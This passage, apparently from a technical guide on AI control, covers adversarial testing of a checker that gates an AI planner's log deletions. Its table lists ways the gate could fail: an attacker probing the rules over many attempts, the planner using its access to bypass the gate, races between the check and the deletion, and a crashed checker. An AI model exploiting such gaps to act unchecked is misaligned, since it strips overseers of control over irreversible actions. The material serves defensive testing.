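A more realistic test gives an attacker, either a person or a capable model, the checker's rules and error messages and allows perhaps 1,000 attempts. The testers record how many attempts it takes to get a harmful plan accepted. If the attacker fails, the result applies only to that attacker and that number of attempts. After each repair, the testers need new cases, because the developers have adjusted the checker to the old ones.

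### Evidence to ask for before allowing irreversible actions

A reviewer shouldn't let good results in one area make up for a serious failure in another. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industry, applies this principle by withholding an overall ranking from any system that fails one of its hard tests. Before the planner may delete logs unattended, the reviewer should see all of the following:

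| Evidence | How the check could otherwise fail |
|---|---|
| Records of the system's state before and after real calls to the current version of each tool | The effect model is wrong or out of date |
| Results for each kind of planted omission, with the number that the checker blocked in advance | A good average hides a kind of effect that the checker never stops |
| A comparison of the rules with the policy, and results on rules that the developers didn't see | A requirement has no rule, or the rule is too weak |
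| A list of all accounts that can delete logs, with failed attempts to use the planner's access to bypass the gate | The planner deletes files without a check |
| A test in which another program changes a log between the check and the deletion | The gate acts on an outdated state |
| A test in which the checker crashes, runs out of time or receives incomplete data | The gate accepts a call that nobody has checked |
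| A test in which the reply to a call gets lost | The gate repeats an action that has already happened |
| The settings and scheduled jobs that affect the archive, for as long as the company must keep the logs | The copies disappear after the originals |
| Wrongly refused calls in a month of ordinary jobs, and how staff responded to them | Staff loosen the rules or turn the checker off |
| A report from an attacker who knew the rules, with the number of attempts | The planner finds a gap by trying many plans |
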